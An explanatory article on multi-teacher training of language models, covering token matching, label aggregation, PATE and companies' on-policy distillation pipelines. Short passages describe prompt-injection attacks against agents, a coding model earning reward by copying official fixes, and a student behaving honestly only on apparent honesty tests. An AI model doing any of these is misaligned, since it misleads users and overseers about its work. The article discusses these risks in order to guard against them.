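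Other researchers have kept the probabilities and improved the matching. *Probabilistic Token Alignment for Large Language Model Fusion* (2025) matches tokens by the models' scores as well as by spelling. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) assigns each teacher token to the longest student token it begins with and adds up the probabilities. If "bell" is the longest match for two teacher tokens with probabilities of 0.17 and 0.09, the student's target for "bell" is 0.26. *CSD* (2026) compares the probabilities that teacher and student give to the same stretch of text, and groups all other outcomes into one so that the total is still 1. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) works with bytes, the units of stored text that all tokenizers share, and suggests that this could let a student learn from a group of dissimilar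 models.

Poor token matching can leave a student worse at a task than the same training without a teacher. In *X-Token*, Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Llama-3.2-1B with Qwen3-4B as its teacher. GOLD, an earlier method, matches identical tokens where it can and pairs the rest by probability rank, including all 1,100 of Llama's tokens for two- and three-digit numbers. The student trained with GOLD scored 2.56% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, compared with 10.25% after the same training without a teacher. The researchers' own method links "201" mainly to the "2" that the teacher would write first, and its student scored 15.54%.

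They also tried several teachers at once, summing a weighted loss for each teacher. With Phi-4-mini as the only teacher, the student averaged 39.18 on five tests. Adding Llama-3.2-3B raised this to 40.48, but adding Qwen3-4B lowered it to 38.49, even though Qwen was the strongest of the three models and Llama was by far the weakest. On GSM8K, the student with Phi and Qwen scored 14.63%, lower than with either teacher alone.

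Sreenivas and colleagues think Llama helped because its strengths complemented Phi's, while Qwen's overlapped. Their experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. Llama-3.2-3B shares the student's vocabulary and model family, so its predictions needed no translation and may have been easier to learn. Phi and Qwen also split numbers differently, which could explain why their combination did so badly at mathematics.

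### Combining labels

When the teachers supply labels, the mixture formula still applies, with y as a verdict such as "harmful" or "safe". If the developer trains on every individual label, the student learns the vote shares. But developers often reduce the labels to one per item first, usually by majority vote. The student then learns which label won, but not how close the vote was.

Majority voting treats all labellers as equally reliable. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates how reliable each one is, without needing to know any true labels. It gives each labeller a table of error rates, C_k(c, l), the probability that labeller k says l when the truth is c. If π_c is the overall frequency of true label c, then

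P(truth is c | labels) ∝ π_c × Π_k C_k(c, l_k)

The method alternates between estimating the true labels from the raters' error rates and estimating the error rates from those labels, until the estimates stop changing. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes these steps for language models acting as raters.

For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Cho each label the same 100 chatbot answers:

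| Ana | Ben | Cho | Answers | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | harmful | harmful | 18 | harmful |
| safe | harmful | harmful | 2 | harmful |
| safe | harmful | safe | 20 | safe |
| safe | safe | harmful | 20 | safe |
| safe | safe | safe | 40 | safe |

The first step is to treat the majority label as the truth, which makes 20 answers harmful and 80 safe. Ana calls 2 of the 20 harmful answers safe, an error rate of 0.1, and makes no mistakes on the safe ones. Ben and Cho correctly label every harmful answer, but each calls 20 of the 80 safe answers harmful, an error rate of 0.25.

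Now use these rates to reconsider the two answers that Ana called safe and the others called harmful:

harmful: 0.2 × 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.02

safe: 0.8 × 1 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.05

The probability that they are harmful is 0.02 / 0.07, or 29%, so the method's result goes against the majority. A second round lowers it to 9%. The probability is low because Ana rarely misses anything, while Ben and Cho both raise many false alarms and should sometimes raise one together by chance.

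The developer can train on the final verdict or on the probability. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) tries the probability and the plain vote share as soft labels. For the disputed answers, 67% of the votes are for "harmful", so the choice of label greatly affects what the student learns.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports that Dawid–Skene was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting at recovering the true labels of shop products. The gain was only 3.0 to 3.5 points when none of the labellers was adversarial. But all the labellers were simulated, and simulated labellers can satisfy the method's assumptions better than real ones.

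The main assumption is that, for a given true label, the labellers make mistakes independently, which is why the formula multiplies their error rates. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) makes this assumption for four AI systems reading administrative records, and *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) makes it for two language models sorting comments in computer code.

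Language models descended from the same model may well make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, Ben and Cho are two copies of one model. They always agree, so they always form the majority, and the method starts by estimating their error rate as zero. It then counts every disagreement with Ana as her error and never corrects this, even if she was right each time.

One remedy is to add some answers from outside the pool. The GitHub study used 400 human labels to set the starting error rates. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) explains that if you know enough true labels, you can measure the error rates by counting and apply the same formula, and that Dawid–Skene approximates this when you know too few.

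Another approach uses information about how the labellers' answers relate to one another. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) combined the answers of eight language models in this way on three datasets, and reported that its methods beat both majority voting and Dawid–Skene.

None of these methods can distinguish an error from a difference of opinion. If Ana called the two answers safe because she has a different idea of what counts as harm, the method still estimates a single true label for each answer and treats the disagreement as somebody's mistake.

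### One noisy vote from many teachers

*Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), a method meant to keep a student from revealing private records, such as patients' medical histories. It was designed to limit what the student could get from any one teacher, whereas the methods described so far try to get as much as possible out of the teachers.

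They split the private data into separate parts and trained one teacher on each part. They then showed the teachers unlabelled public examples and counted the votes n_j for each possible label j. Before announcing a winner, they added random noise to every count:

label = the j with the largest n_j + noise_j

The student trains on public examples, some of which carry these winning labels. It has no access to the private data, the vote counts or any teacher's probabilities.

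Suppose 250 teachers classify a handwritten digit, and 200 vote for "7", 30 for "1" and 20 for other digits. If one teacher switches from "7" to "1", the chance of "1" beating "7" rises from 0.053% to 0.058% with the noise Papernot and colleagues used. In a close vote of 126 to 124, one switch to the runner-up raises its chance of winning from 47.5% to 50%, whereas without noise the same switch would turn a certain loss into a tie.

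The proof covers every possible set of votes. At this noise level, one teacher can change the probability of any outcome of a single vote by a factor of at most e^0.1, about 1.11. The proof holds however that teacher changes, so it would apply to a sabotaged teacher as well as to one with slightly different data.

The limit loosens as the student is trained on more labels from the teachers. For a student that learned to read digits from 100 labels, the reported bound meant that one teacher could multiply the chance of any outcome by at most about 7.7 and add at most 1 in 100,000. A 1 in 10,000 chance of learning some odd behaviour without a rogue teacher would become at most about 8 in 10,000 with one. For a student that learned to read house numbers from 1,000 labels, the factor was about 3,600, which is hardly a limit. These are worst-case bounds, and a single teacher's actual influence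 is probably much smaller.

The student trained to recognise digits was still accurate. The teachers averaged 83.9% individually, and their noisy vote was right 93.2% of the time. The student reached 98.0% by also learning from unlabelled examples, compared with 99.2% for a model trained on all the private data at once.

Later versions ask the teachers fewer questions. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) replaced the original noise with Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, and answered only questions on which the teachers largely agreed. It also proposed skipping questions the student could already answer confidently. In the version that *DPlis* (2021) describes, the leading vote count must first pass a noisy threshold. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) tested a wider family of noise distributions and found Gaussian noise was close to the best.

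PATE limits what a single teacher can pass on. If most teachers share a habit, their answers win the vote and the student learns the habit. Training the teachers on separate data doesn't prevent this when they all start from the same base model.

A developer with three language models would find PATE hard to apply. Noise large enough to hide one vote out of 250 would overwhelm all three of her models' votes. PATE also needs teachers to choose from a short list of labels, but two models asked for an essay will almost never write the same one. The teachers could vote on whether to refuse a request, but a person or a model would still have to write the refusal, and the vote would not protect the student from that writer's influence.

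## Letting several teachers score the student's own answers

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and a teacher scores them. Developers call the version with several teachers multi-teacher on-policy distillation, or MOPD. The teachers are usually specialist copies of one model, so their token lists match and their probabilities are easy to get.

### How a training step works

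The developer starts with a model that has had general SFT and makes one copy of it for each domain. She trains each copy by reinforcement learning on that domain alone, for example by rewarding correct final answers in mathematics and programs that pass their tests in coding. She then freezes the copies, which become the teachers. The student usually starts from the same model they did. Training repeats five steps:

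1. Draw a prompt from a mixture of the domains.
2. Let the student answer it.
3. Send the answer to the teacher for that prompt's domain.
4. Give every token in the answer the score log p_teacher − log p_student, where each p is the probability that model gives the token after all the text before it.
5. Update the student so that tokens with positive scores become more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

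Suppose the student writes a token to which it assigned a probability of 0.20, and the teacher assigns it 0.60. The score is ln 0.60 − ln 0.20 = +1.10. If the student assigned the token 0.30 and the teacher assigns it only 0.02, the score is −2.71. If both assign it the same probability, the score is zero.

Training minimises the reverse KL divergence at each position of the student's own answers:

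L = E[ (1/|y|) Σ_t Σ_v q(v) log (q(v) / p_d(v)) ]

Here y is the student's answer, |y| is its length, t is a position in it, and v runs over the vocabulary. At that position, q(v) is the student's probability for token v, and p_d(v) is the probability from the teacher for domain d. The scores are a sample of this quantity with the sign reversed. In the example, suppose there is just one other possible token, with a probability of 0.50 from the student and 0.38 from the teacher, so its score is −0.27. The average score, weighted by the student's probabilities, is 0.20 × 1.10 − 0.30 × 2.71 − 0.50 × 0.27 = −0.73, so the reverse KL is 0.73.

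If the earlier tokens are held fixed, the gradient of this loss is minus the average of the score times the gradient of log q for the token the student wrote. Reinforcement learning uses the same formula with a reward in place of the score, so developers can run this method on software they already have.

The teachers score only what the student writes, so they will rarely have the chance to encourage a useful step that the student takes once in 10,000 attempts. *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) notes that the method therefore assumes a student that already performs adequately. The same reasoning suggests that a student will pick up a teacher's habit more easily if it already shows that habit occasionally. Because the scores reflect all of a teacher's preferences, the student may still take on the teacher's dispositions without reading anything the teacher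 wrote.

### Why developers moved away from pooled transcripts

A student trained on transcripts practises continuing text that its teachers wrote. When it works alone, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Suppose the student often drops a minus sign, which its mathematics teacher almost never does. The transcripts then contain few examples of how to recover, and one mistake can lead to another. With on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the lines the student writes after dropping the sign, and the student learns which continuations the teacher would favour from there.

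The other advantage of routing by domain is that each prompt has one teacher. In the earlier example of a shuffled pool, half the data came from a teacher that nearly always refused a borderline request and half from two teachers that seldom did, so the student refused about half the time. With routing, the student's target on that request is what that domain's teacher would do. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) points out that the same teacher scores every token of an answer. Some conflict remains because every teacher's scores change the same parameters, and *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) warns that the resulting updates can work against each other.

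Xiaomi still uses pooled transcripts. Its model MiMo-V2-Flash goes through SFT on millions of examples, with answers from the company's own specialised models, before any teacher scores it. At DeepSeek, on-policy distillation replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning, in which one model trained on all the domains at once.

### Xiaomi's comparison

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), most of them at Xiaomi, ran the most direct test of these alternatives in *MOPD*, published on 29 June. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them for each token. They gave the base model general SFT, then trained three specialists from it, one each in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering.

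Every method started from the same SFT model or from its three specialists. Mixed reinforcement learning trained one model on all three domains together. Sequential training covered instruction following first, then mathematics, then software. For offline fine-tuning, the researchers trained the student on the previous section's shuffled pool of transcripts from the three specialists. They also merged the specialists' parameters directly, either by averaging them or by task arithmetic, which adds each specialist's parameter changes to the shared starting model.

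AIME25 and AIME26 consist of competition math problems, IFBench and IFEval test whether the model follows instructions, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether it can fix real software bugs. Scores are percentages, except in the last column.

| Method | AIME25 | AIME26 | IFBench | IFEval | SWE-bench Verified | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before merging | 45.42 | 54.48 | 42.69 | 84.17 | 35.80 | 0 |
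| Specialist for that domain | 54.79 | 63.65 | 78.40 | 95.50 | 51.20 | 1 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 52.71 | 63.75 | 75.00 | 94.58 | 48.80 | 0.882 |
| Sequential training | 48.54 | 61.88 | 77.11 | 95.80 | 47.80 | 0.775 |
| Offline fine-tuning | 51.56 | 63.44 | 80.95 | 93.35 | 45.80 | 0.824 |
| Averaged parameters | 47.81 | 59.58 | 53.74 | 88.79 | 39.60 | 0.328 |
| Task arithmetic | 49.38 | 63.96 | 78.23 | 95.81 | 48.80 | 0.857 |
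| MOPD | 51.46 | 65.31 | 77.89 | 93.84 | 50.40 | 0.937 |

The normalised score shows how much of the gap between student and specialist a method closed. For each domain it is

(method − student) / (specialist − student)

and the last column averages the three domains.

MOPD had the highest normalised score but came first on only two of the five tests. Mixed reinforcement learning did better on AIME25, offline fine-tuning did better on IFBench, and three of the other methods did better on IFEval. MOPD's advantage was that it closed 91% to 95% of the gap in every domain. Sequential training closed 98% of the gap in instruction following but only 57% in mathematics, where the model got worse while it trained on software. Offline fine-tuning slightly exceeded the specialist at following instructions but closed only 65% of the gap in software engineering, where a task can take up to 50 turns and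 an early mistake can affect more of the later ones.

MOPD solved only eight more of the 500 SWE-bench tasks than mixed reinforcement learning did. The researchers ran each task once, so a second run could plausibly change the order of the top methods. The gap between MOPD and sequential training in mathematics is much larger.

MOPD also used less data in the merging stage. It levelled off near the specialists' scores after about 25,000 samples in instruction following and 30,000 in software, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain to come close. But training the three specialists had already taken about 500,000 sequences, roughly as many as mixed reinforcement learning used altogether, so MOPD saves data only for a developer who already has the specialists or wants them anyway. Even without that saving, separate teams can train the specialists in parallel,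 and a failed run in one domain doesn't force the others to restart.

Ma and colleagues ran a second round. They trained new specialists in mathematics and instruction following, starting from the merged student, and then distilled the specialists into that student. The normalised score rose from 0.937 to 0.986.

### An unrelated teacher can make the student worse

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics. The student's AIME26 score fell from 54.48% before training to 51.56% after. The teachers for the other two domains stayed the same, and the scores there held up.

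The likely reason is that the student and the large mathematics teacher were too far apart. Their divergence per token was about 0.19 at the start, compared with about 0.04 between the student and the original specialist. The student kept writing text to which the large model assigned low probability, so most of the scores were penalties, which discouraged that text without showing what to write instead. A variant of the method that compares the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position did even worse with the large model, leaving the student with 0.42% on AIME26. With the original specialist, the two variants performed about equally well.

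*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA had a similar problem combining teachers from the same project when their training pipelines differed substantially. Before the teachers started scoring the student's answers, NVIDIA remedied this by giving the student a short SFT warm-up on the kind of data they had trained on.

The method works best with teachers that share the student's lineage, but it is also with these teachers that experimenters have seen subliminal learning most reliably. A developer who uses unrelated teachers to avoid this risk may find that they teach the student badly.

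A specialist that shares the student's starting model can still have outside teachers. NVIDIA fine-tuned its science and mathematics specialist on reasoning that DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote, including about 545,000 mathematics solutions. If the warm-up drew on that data, the student also trained directly on DeepSeek's text. In Xiaomi's experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote the instruction-following answers used to train the SFT model from which the student and all three specialists started.

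### Four companies' versions

The method has a different place in each of the large pipelines that describe it.

| Model | Teachers | Purpose | What the teacher scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Specialists in search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety | Combine the specialists | The token the student wrote, with a reward for the whole answer added |
| GLM-5 | Copies saved at the end of earlier training stages | Recover skills lost along the way | The token the student wrote |
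| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists | Combine the specialists, instead of mixed reinforcement learning | Every token in the vocabulary |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | More than ten specialists, and a copy of the student | Combine the specialists, in two rounds | The token the student wrote |

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares the student with its best teacher on twelve tests. The student scored higher on eight and lower on four. It fell furthest behind on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, where it scored 45.4 against the teacher's 51.7. Its creative-writing score fell from 90.1 before distillation to 86.2 after. These figures don't support the report's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance "across all domains". Ma and colleagues' later paper includes the same model but leaves out the BrowseComp and creative-writing tests, possibly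 because its table covers only teachers that had reinforcement learning.

*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes a model that went through SFT and then reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent work and general conversation. At each stage, the model lost some of what it had learned in earlier ones. In a final stage, copies of the model saved from earlier stages act as its teachers, each on prompts from its own training set. The aim is to restore old skills rather than add new ones.

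*DeepSeek-V4* differs most in how it computes the scores. In the three-token example above, the student's score is +1.10, −2.71 or −0.27, depending on which token it writes. DeepSeek found that this randomness often made training unstable, so it compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary at each position. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) does the same with twelve specialists. *Motif 3* (2026) uses seven specialists and scores only the token written, although its software could compare the full vocabulary.

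DeepSeek's objective is a weighted sum of the divergences from all its experts:

L = Σ_i w_i KL(q ‖ p_i)

Each prompt in DeepSeek's pipeline probably has a single teacher, as in the other three pipelines. According to the report, the student learns from whichever expert is relevant to the task, and DeepSeek's software sorts the training samples by teacher. If every expert scored every answer instead, the student would do best by matching the weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities. With that average, as the previous section explained, one teacher that gives a response a probability near zero can almost rule it out.

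In all four, the developer chooses how many prompts each domain gets. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adjusts those numbers during training.

### Missing teachers, mistaken teachers and ceilings

Some prompts fall outside every specialist's domain. A proposal called CaMOPD addresses this problem, and NVIDIA already uses a simple remedy. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), these prompts go to a "self-anchor", a frozen copy of the student from the start of training. At first the two models are identical, so every score is zero. Suppose training with the other teachers then lowers the student's chance of refusing some request from 0.60 to 0.40. A refusal now scores log 0.60 − log 0.40 = +0.41, and agreeing to the request scores −0.41, so the student moves back towards its old behaviour. The self-anchor received 5% of the prompts in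 the first of two stages and 10% in the second. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 also uses a frozen copy of the student to limit drift.

An anchor like this preserves the student's existing behavior on those prompts, good or bad. It prevents drift only if its prompts resemble the situations where drift would occur, and 5% of the prompts may not cover many of those situations.

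A teacher can also be wrong. If it confidently prefers a false step, that step gets a positive score and the student learns the error. MAD-OPD, another proposal, has the teachers debate one another so that one teacher's mistake doesn't pass straight to the student. Debate should help most when the teachers make different mistakes. It may not catch an error that all the specialists inherited from their base model.

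MiMo-V2-Flash has a different safeguard, which adds a reward for the outcome to each token's score:

score = log p_teacher − log p_student + α × outcome advantage

The outcome advantage is high when the whole answer passes a check and low when it fails, and α sets its weight. If the teacher scores a wrong solution highly, the outcome advantage can counteract that score. This needs a reliable check. MiMo's developers have answer keys and program tests for some tasks, but for helpfulness and safety they rely on another language model that grades answers against a rubric. Motif 3 and Solar Open 2 are trained on the teachers' scores alone, without outcome rewards.

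In the second stage for Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA limited how strongly a teacher can discourage a token by replacing the teacher's probabilities with a blend of 20% teacher and 80% current student. In the earlier example, the teacher gave 0.02 to a token the student gave 0.30. The blend is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.244, so the score shrinks from −2.71 to −0.21. Even if the teacher gives a token zero probability, the score can't go below log 0.8, or about −0.22. NVIDIA introduced this to keep training stable, but it also makes a teacher take longer to suppress something the student does often.

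Finally, a student that copies its teacher perfectly has no reason to get better than the teacher. MiMo-V2-Flash did beat its best teacher on several tests, so this ceiling isn't strict, and outcome rewards or a second round with new specialists can raise it. A method called ExOPD tries to go past the teacher directly. As *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* explains, ordinary on-policy distillation is equivalent to rewarding the student for log (p_teacher / p_reference) while penalising it for moving away from a frozen reference model. ExOPD multiplies that reward by a number λ greater than 1. The probabilities the student should then aim for are

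q ∝ p_reference × (p_teacher / p_reference)^λ

With λ = 1, the target is just the teacher. Suppose the reference model gets a step right with probability 0.5 and its specialist with probability 0.8, so the odds of a correct step rise from 1 to 4. With λ = 1.5, ExOPD aims for odds of 4^1.5 = 8, a probability of 0.89.

The formula amplifies every difference between teacher and reference, whether or not it is an improvement. If specialist training had also raised the chance of recommending the cheapest option regardless of safety from 10% to 20%, the student's target would be about 27%. A developer who uses ExOPD therefore has more reason to check what else changed when she trained her specialists.

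### Who teaches honesty

Routing assigns each prompt to a teacher by subject, but honesty matters in every subject. A student may claim to have checked a proof when it hasn't, hide a failing test in a coding task, or invent a source for an essay. Only the mathematics, coding or writing teacher would score these answers. Adding an honesty teacher would not change that, since it would score only the prompts assigned to it. The student might apply what it learned from that teacher to mathematics, or it might learn to be honest only on prompts that look like honesty tests.

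*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists choosing the relevant teacher and handling conflicts between domains among the decisions required in every such pipeline. The companies' reports explain how they choose a teacher for mathematics or coding, but include much less about conduct that crosses domains.

MiMo-V2-Flash has a teacher for "safety alignment", and its developers rewarded safe answers in open-ended conversation. The model's report doesn't list honesty as a teacher domain, and none of the twelve tests that compare the student with its teachers measures honesty or safety. The results show that the coding skill survived distillation, but not whether the safety training did.

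DeepSeek-V4's account of its specialists and their distillation names no teacher for safety or honesty.

In GLM-5, the general stage of reinforcement learning targets factual errors, made-up knowledge, logical slips and failures to follow instructions. The copy of the model saved after that stage becomes one of the teachers. But the mathematics prompts come from the earlier reasoning stage, and their teacher is the copy saved at the end of that stage. If the GLM-5 report's description is complete, the last step of training pulls the student's behaviour on mathematics problems towards a model that hadn't yet been trained against making up knowledge. Whether this makes the student less honest about mathematics would depend on how much the general stage changed the model's behaviour on those problems.

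Nemotron 3 Ultra goes furthest in using teachers to cover conduct as well as skills. NVIDIA trained one of its specialists in instruction following and factuality, and rewarded it for declining to answer when it was uncertain. In Nemotron 3.5 Super, the alignment teacher includes this training, and it scored the student's answers to 20% of the prompts in the first stage and 30% in the second. Nemotron 3 Ultra also had an "agentic safety" teacher for cases where a document the model reads while working for a user contains hidden instructions from someone else. An automatic check counted the model as safe if it didn't carry out the attacker's action. Both teachers cover specific parts of good conduct, but neither scores what the student does on an ordinary coding task.

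NVIDIA tried to prevent one kind of cheating while training the coding specialist. The model had to repair software that already had an official fix, so it could earn the reward by finding and copying that fix. NVIDIA deleted the later history from each copy of the software and blocked commands that could fetch that history from the internet. A specialist that had learned to copy official fixes would probably have given high scores to a student that tried to do the same.

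## Deciding how much weight each source gets

A source's mixture weight is its share of the training data or of the loss. In the earlier refusal example, the student learned to refuse 53% of the time. Swapping the shares of teachers A and C would lower that to 29%, even with the same teachers giving the same answers. But the best-known methods for choosing weights are designed to make the student more skilled, and the simplest rule isn't designed for any particular goal.

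### Starting from the size of each source

The simplest rule is to shuffle all the data together, which samples each source in proportion to its size. Suppose the developer has 800,000 mathematics solutions from one teacher, 150,000 essays from a second and 50,000 refusals from a third. The mathematics teacher then supplies 80% of the examples and the refusal teacher 5%, perhaps only because solutions were easy to collect.

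A common correction raises each source's size to a power before computing the shares. If source k has n_k examples, its share is

n_k^a / Σ_j n_j^a

With a = 1 the shares are proportional to size, with a = 0 they are equal, and with a = 0.5 they follow the square roots. In a training run of one million examples, the developer's three sources would get these shares:

| Rule | Mathematics | Essays | Refusals | Times the student sees each refusal |
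|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (a = 1) | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1 |
| Square root (a = 0.5) | 59.4% | 25.7% | 14.9% | 3 |
| Equal (a = 0) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 6.7 |

As the last column shows, smoothing repeats examples from the small source. A student that sees the same refusals many times may memorise them instead of learning when to refuse.

These are shares of examples, but training often averages the loss over tokens, so longer answers count for more. If a solution has 2,000 tokens, an essay 1,000 and a refusal 100, the square-root rule gives refusals 15% of the examples but only 1% of the tokens. *Nash-MOPD* (2026) notes the same mismatch between prompts and tokens when specialist teachers score a student's answers.

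### Searching for a better mixture

To adjust the weights by hand, a developer trains a model, removes or shrinks one source, trains again and compares the scores. The Tülu 3 team tested parts of its public fine-tuning collection this way. The method quickly gets expensive because the best share for one source depends on the others. If shares vary in steps of 5% and each source gets at least 5%, there are 171 possible mixtures of three sources and 11,628 of six.

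Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, replaced the search with two small models. Their method is for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, on general text. It has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on some starting mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, while adjusting the weights. At each step, measure how much worse the proxy predicts each source than the reference does (the excess loss). Multiply the source's weight by e raised to that excess, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
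3. Average the weights over the whole run and train the large model on that mixture.

If three sources start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0, one step changes their weights to 44%, 29% and 27%. The proxy is then training on an objective that puts more weight on whatever it does worst at:

min over θ, max over α of Σ_i α_i (loss of θ on source i − loss of reference on source i)

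Here θ stands for the proxy's parameters and α_i for the weight of source i. Some text, such as a list of random numbers, is hard for any model to predict. If the reference model's loss were not subtracted, a source of such text would keep gaining weight even though the model had nothing to learn from it.

Xie and colleagues tried this on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. The method raised the share of one set of web pages from 11% to 61% and cut the share of scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the new mixture scored an average of 6.5 percentage points higher on five question-answering and reading tests than one trained on the old mixture, and it reached that model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. It was even better at predicting text from the sources whose shares had been cut. Training the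 two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one.

The weights were less stable than these results suggest. When Xie and colleagues used a proxy with 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million, a different collection of web pages gained the most weight. They suggest that there may be several good sets of weights. This hardly matters for two collections of web pages, but if the sources were teachers, the size of the proxy could determine which teacher influenced the student most. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) also points out that methods of this kind assume the best mixture for the small model will also be best, or nearly best, for the large one.

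Re-Mix, a 2024 method, applies the same worst-case idea to robots that learn by imitation. Its sources are sets of demonstrations, which can come from people steering a robot by remote control or from automatic controllers. Different robots record movements on different scales, so Re-Mix puts the actions on a common scale before it compares losses. Operators also differ in how fast or gently they move, so the weights affect how the robot moves as well as how often it succeeds.

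Other methods, such as RegMix and Data Mixing Laws, both from 2024, fit a curve to the results of trial runs to predict the loss for a given mixture, then choose the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

### Weights for fine-tuning data

Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, doubt that weights found on a small proxy carry over to fine-tuning, because the models that developers fine-tune have already had different pre-training. They run their trials on the model itself, with small amounts of data. For each source i they assume that the loss follows

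L_i = C_i × (N_i + k_i (N − N_i)^α_i)^(−β_i) + E_i

N is the total number of training tokens, and N_i is the number from source i. The term with k_i converts data from the other sources into an equivalent amount of source i's data, since practice in following instructions also helps with mathematics problems. E_i is the loss that no amount of data would remove. To fit the constants, the researchers change the amount of data from each source in turn to a third, half, twice and three times its normal level, and record the loss. With three sources, this takes 13 short runs. A standard optimiser then finds the weights that minimise the sum of the losses for the full data budget.

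The exponent β_i sets how quickly more data stops helping. For one Llama model, it was 0.051 for instruction following and 0.043 for mathematics. Doubling the effective data therefore removes only about 3.5% of the loss that more data can remove for instruction following, and about 2.9% for mathematics. Because each source's returns diminish, the method doesn't give all the weight to one source.

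In tests with three sources, four models and three data budgets, perplexity averaged only 0.66% above that of the best of 21 mixtures the researchers tried directly. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The best weights changed with the amount of data, so a developer who tunes a mixture on a small pilot should recalculate it for the full run.

The same researchers then divided the Tülu 3 data into six domains, including mathematics and safety, and reweighted them. For Llama 3.1-70B, the method cut mathematics from 57.8% of the data to 12.8% and raised safety from 4.7% to 25.3%. The table compares the resulting model with one trained on the original shares and another trained on equal numbers of tokens from each domain.

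| Test | Original shares | Equal tokens | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1 | 85.5 | 80.4 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 65.3 | 46.7 | 51.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 44.5 | 71.3 | 68.3 |
| Safety (ToxiGen and TruthfulQA) | 47.4 | 49.0 | 52.7 |
| Average, with two general tests | 61.1 | 63.6 | 63.8 |

On average, the fitted weights scored 2.7 points higher than the original shares, but only 0.2 points higher than equal shares, which take the same number of examples from each domain. For Qwen2.5-32B, equal shares did slightly better than the fitted weights, 68.5 against 68.0. On another collection, Orca, a lower loss didn't lead to better test scores. So for skill alone, equal shares are a reasonable starting point.

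The method raised the share of safety data more than fivefold because it calculated that this would reduce the total loss, not because anyone had asked for a safer model. The resulting model was slightly worse at predicting held-out safety text than with the original shares, with a perplexity of 2.231 against 2.214, but its score on the safety tests rose by more than five points. Loss on safety text is evidently a poor guide to how a model answers safety questions.

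Li and colleagues also tried the method on a medical chatbot, judging it only by its loss on medical questions. The best mixture was 67.7% general instruction data and 32.3% medical data. A chatbot trained on this mixture answered 76.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 76.4% for one trained on medical data alone. The general data came from Alpaca-GPT4, which contains answers written by GPT-4. Using this mixture to gain less than half a percentage point would therefore make GPT-4 the teacher for about two thirds of the chatbot's training. The chatbot could also take on any tendencies GPT-4 has when a patient asks for something risky.

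*DomainPilot* (2026) fits curves to estimate how fast the loss falls in each domain, calculates a rough mixture, and then tests other mixtures within 20% of it. On Qwen3-1.7B, this improved scores by up to 3.8% on a programming test and about 2% on a general-knowledge test, with no extra data or computation.

### Changing the weights while specialists teach

In on-policy distillation, the developer can adjust the weights during training, because the teachers' scores already show how far the student is from each of them. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) looked into why a 3-billion-parameter student fell well short of its three specialist teachers, which covered mathematics, programming and instruction following. Ordinary training closed only 35.6% of the gap between the student's starting score and the specialists' scores, and instruction following did worst.

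The main problem was answer length. Instruction following had 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens in the loss, because its answers averaged 409 tokens, while answers in the other two domains averaged about 10,500. Giving it a third of the tokens by sampling alone would have required about 34 times as many prompts. A safety teacher could lose influence in the same way. NVIDIA's alignment teacher scored 20% to 30% of the prompts, but if the answers were short and NVIDIA averaged over tokens, the teacher's share of the loss would be much smaller.

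Gao and colleagues made three changes. First, they multiplied each domain's loss by its target share divided by its actual share of the tokens, so each domain counted for a third. Second, they gave more weight to domains where the student was still far from its teacher. Third, when they used one batch of answers for several updates, they recomputed the student's probabilities before each update so the scores stayed current. Together, the changes brought recovery to 83.4%.

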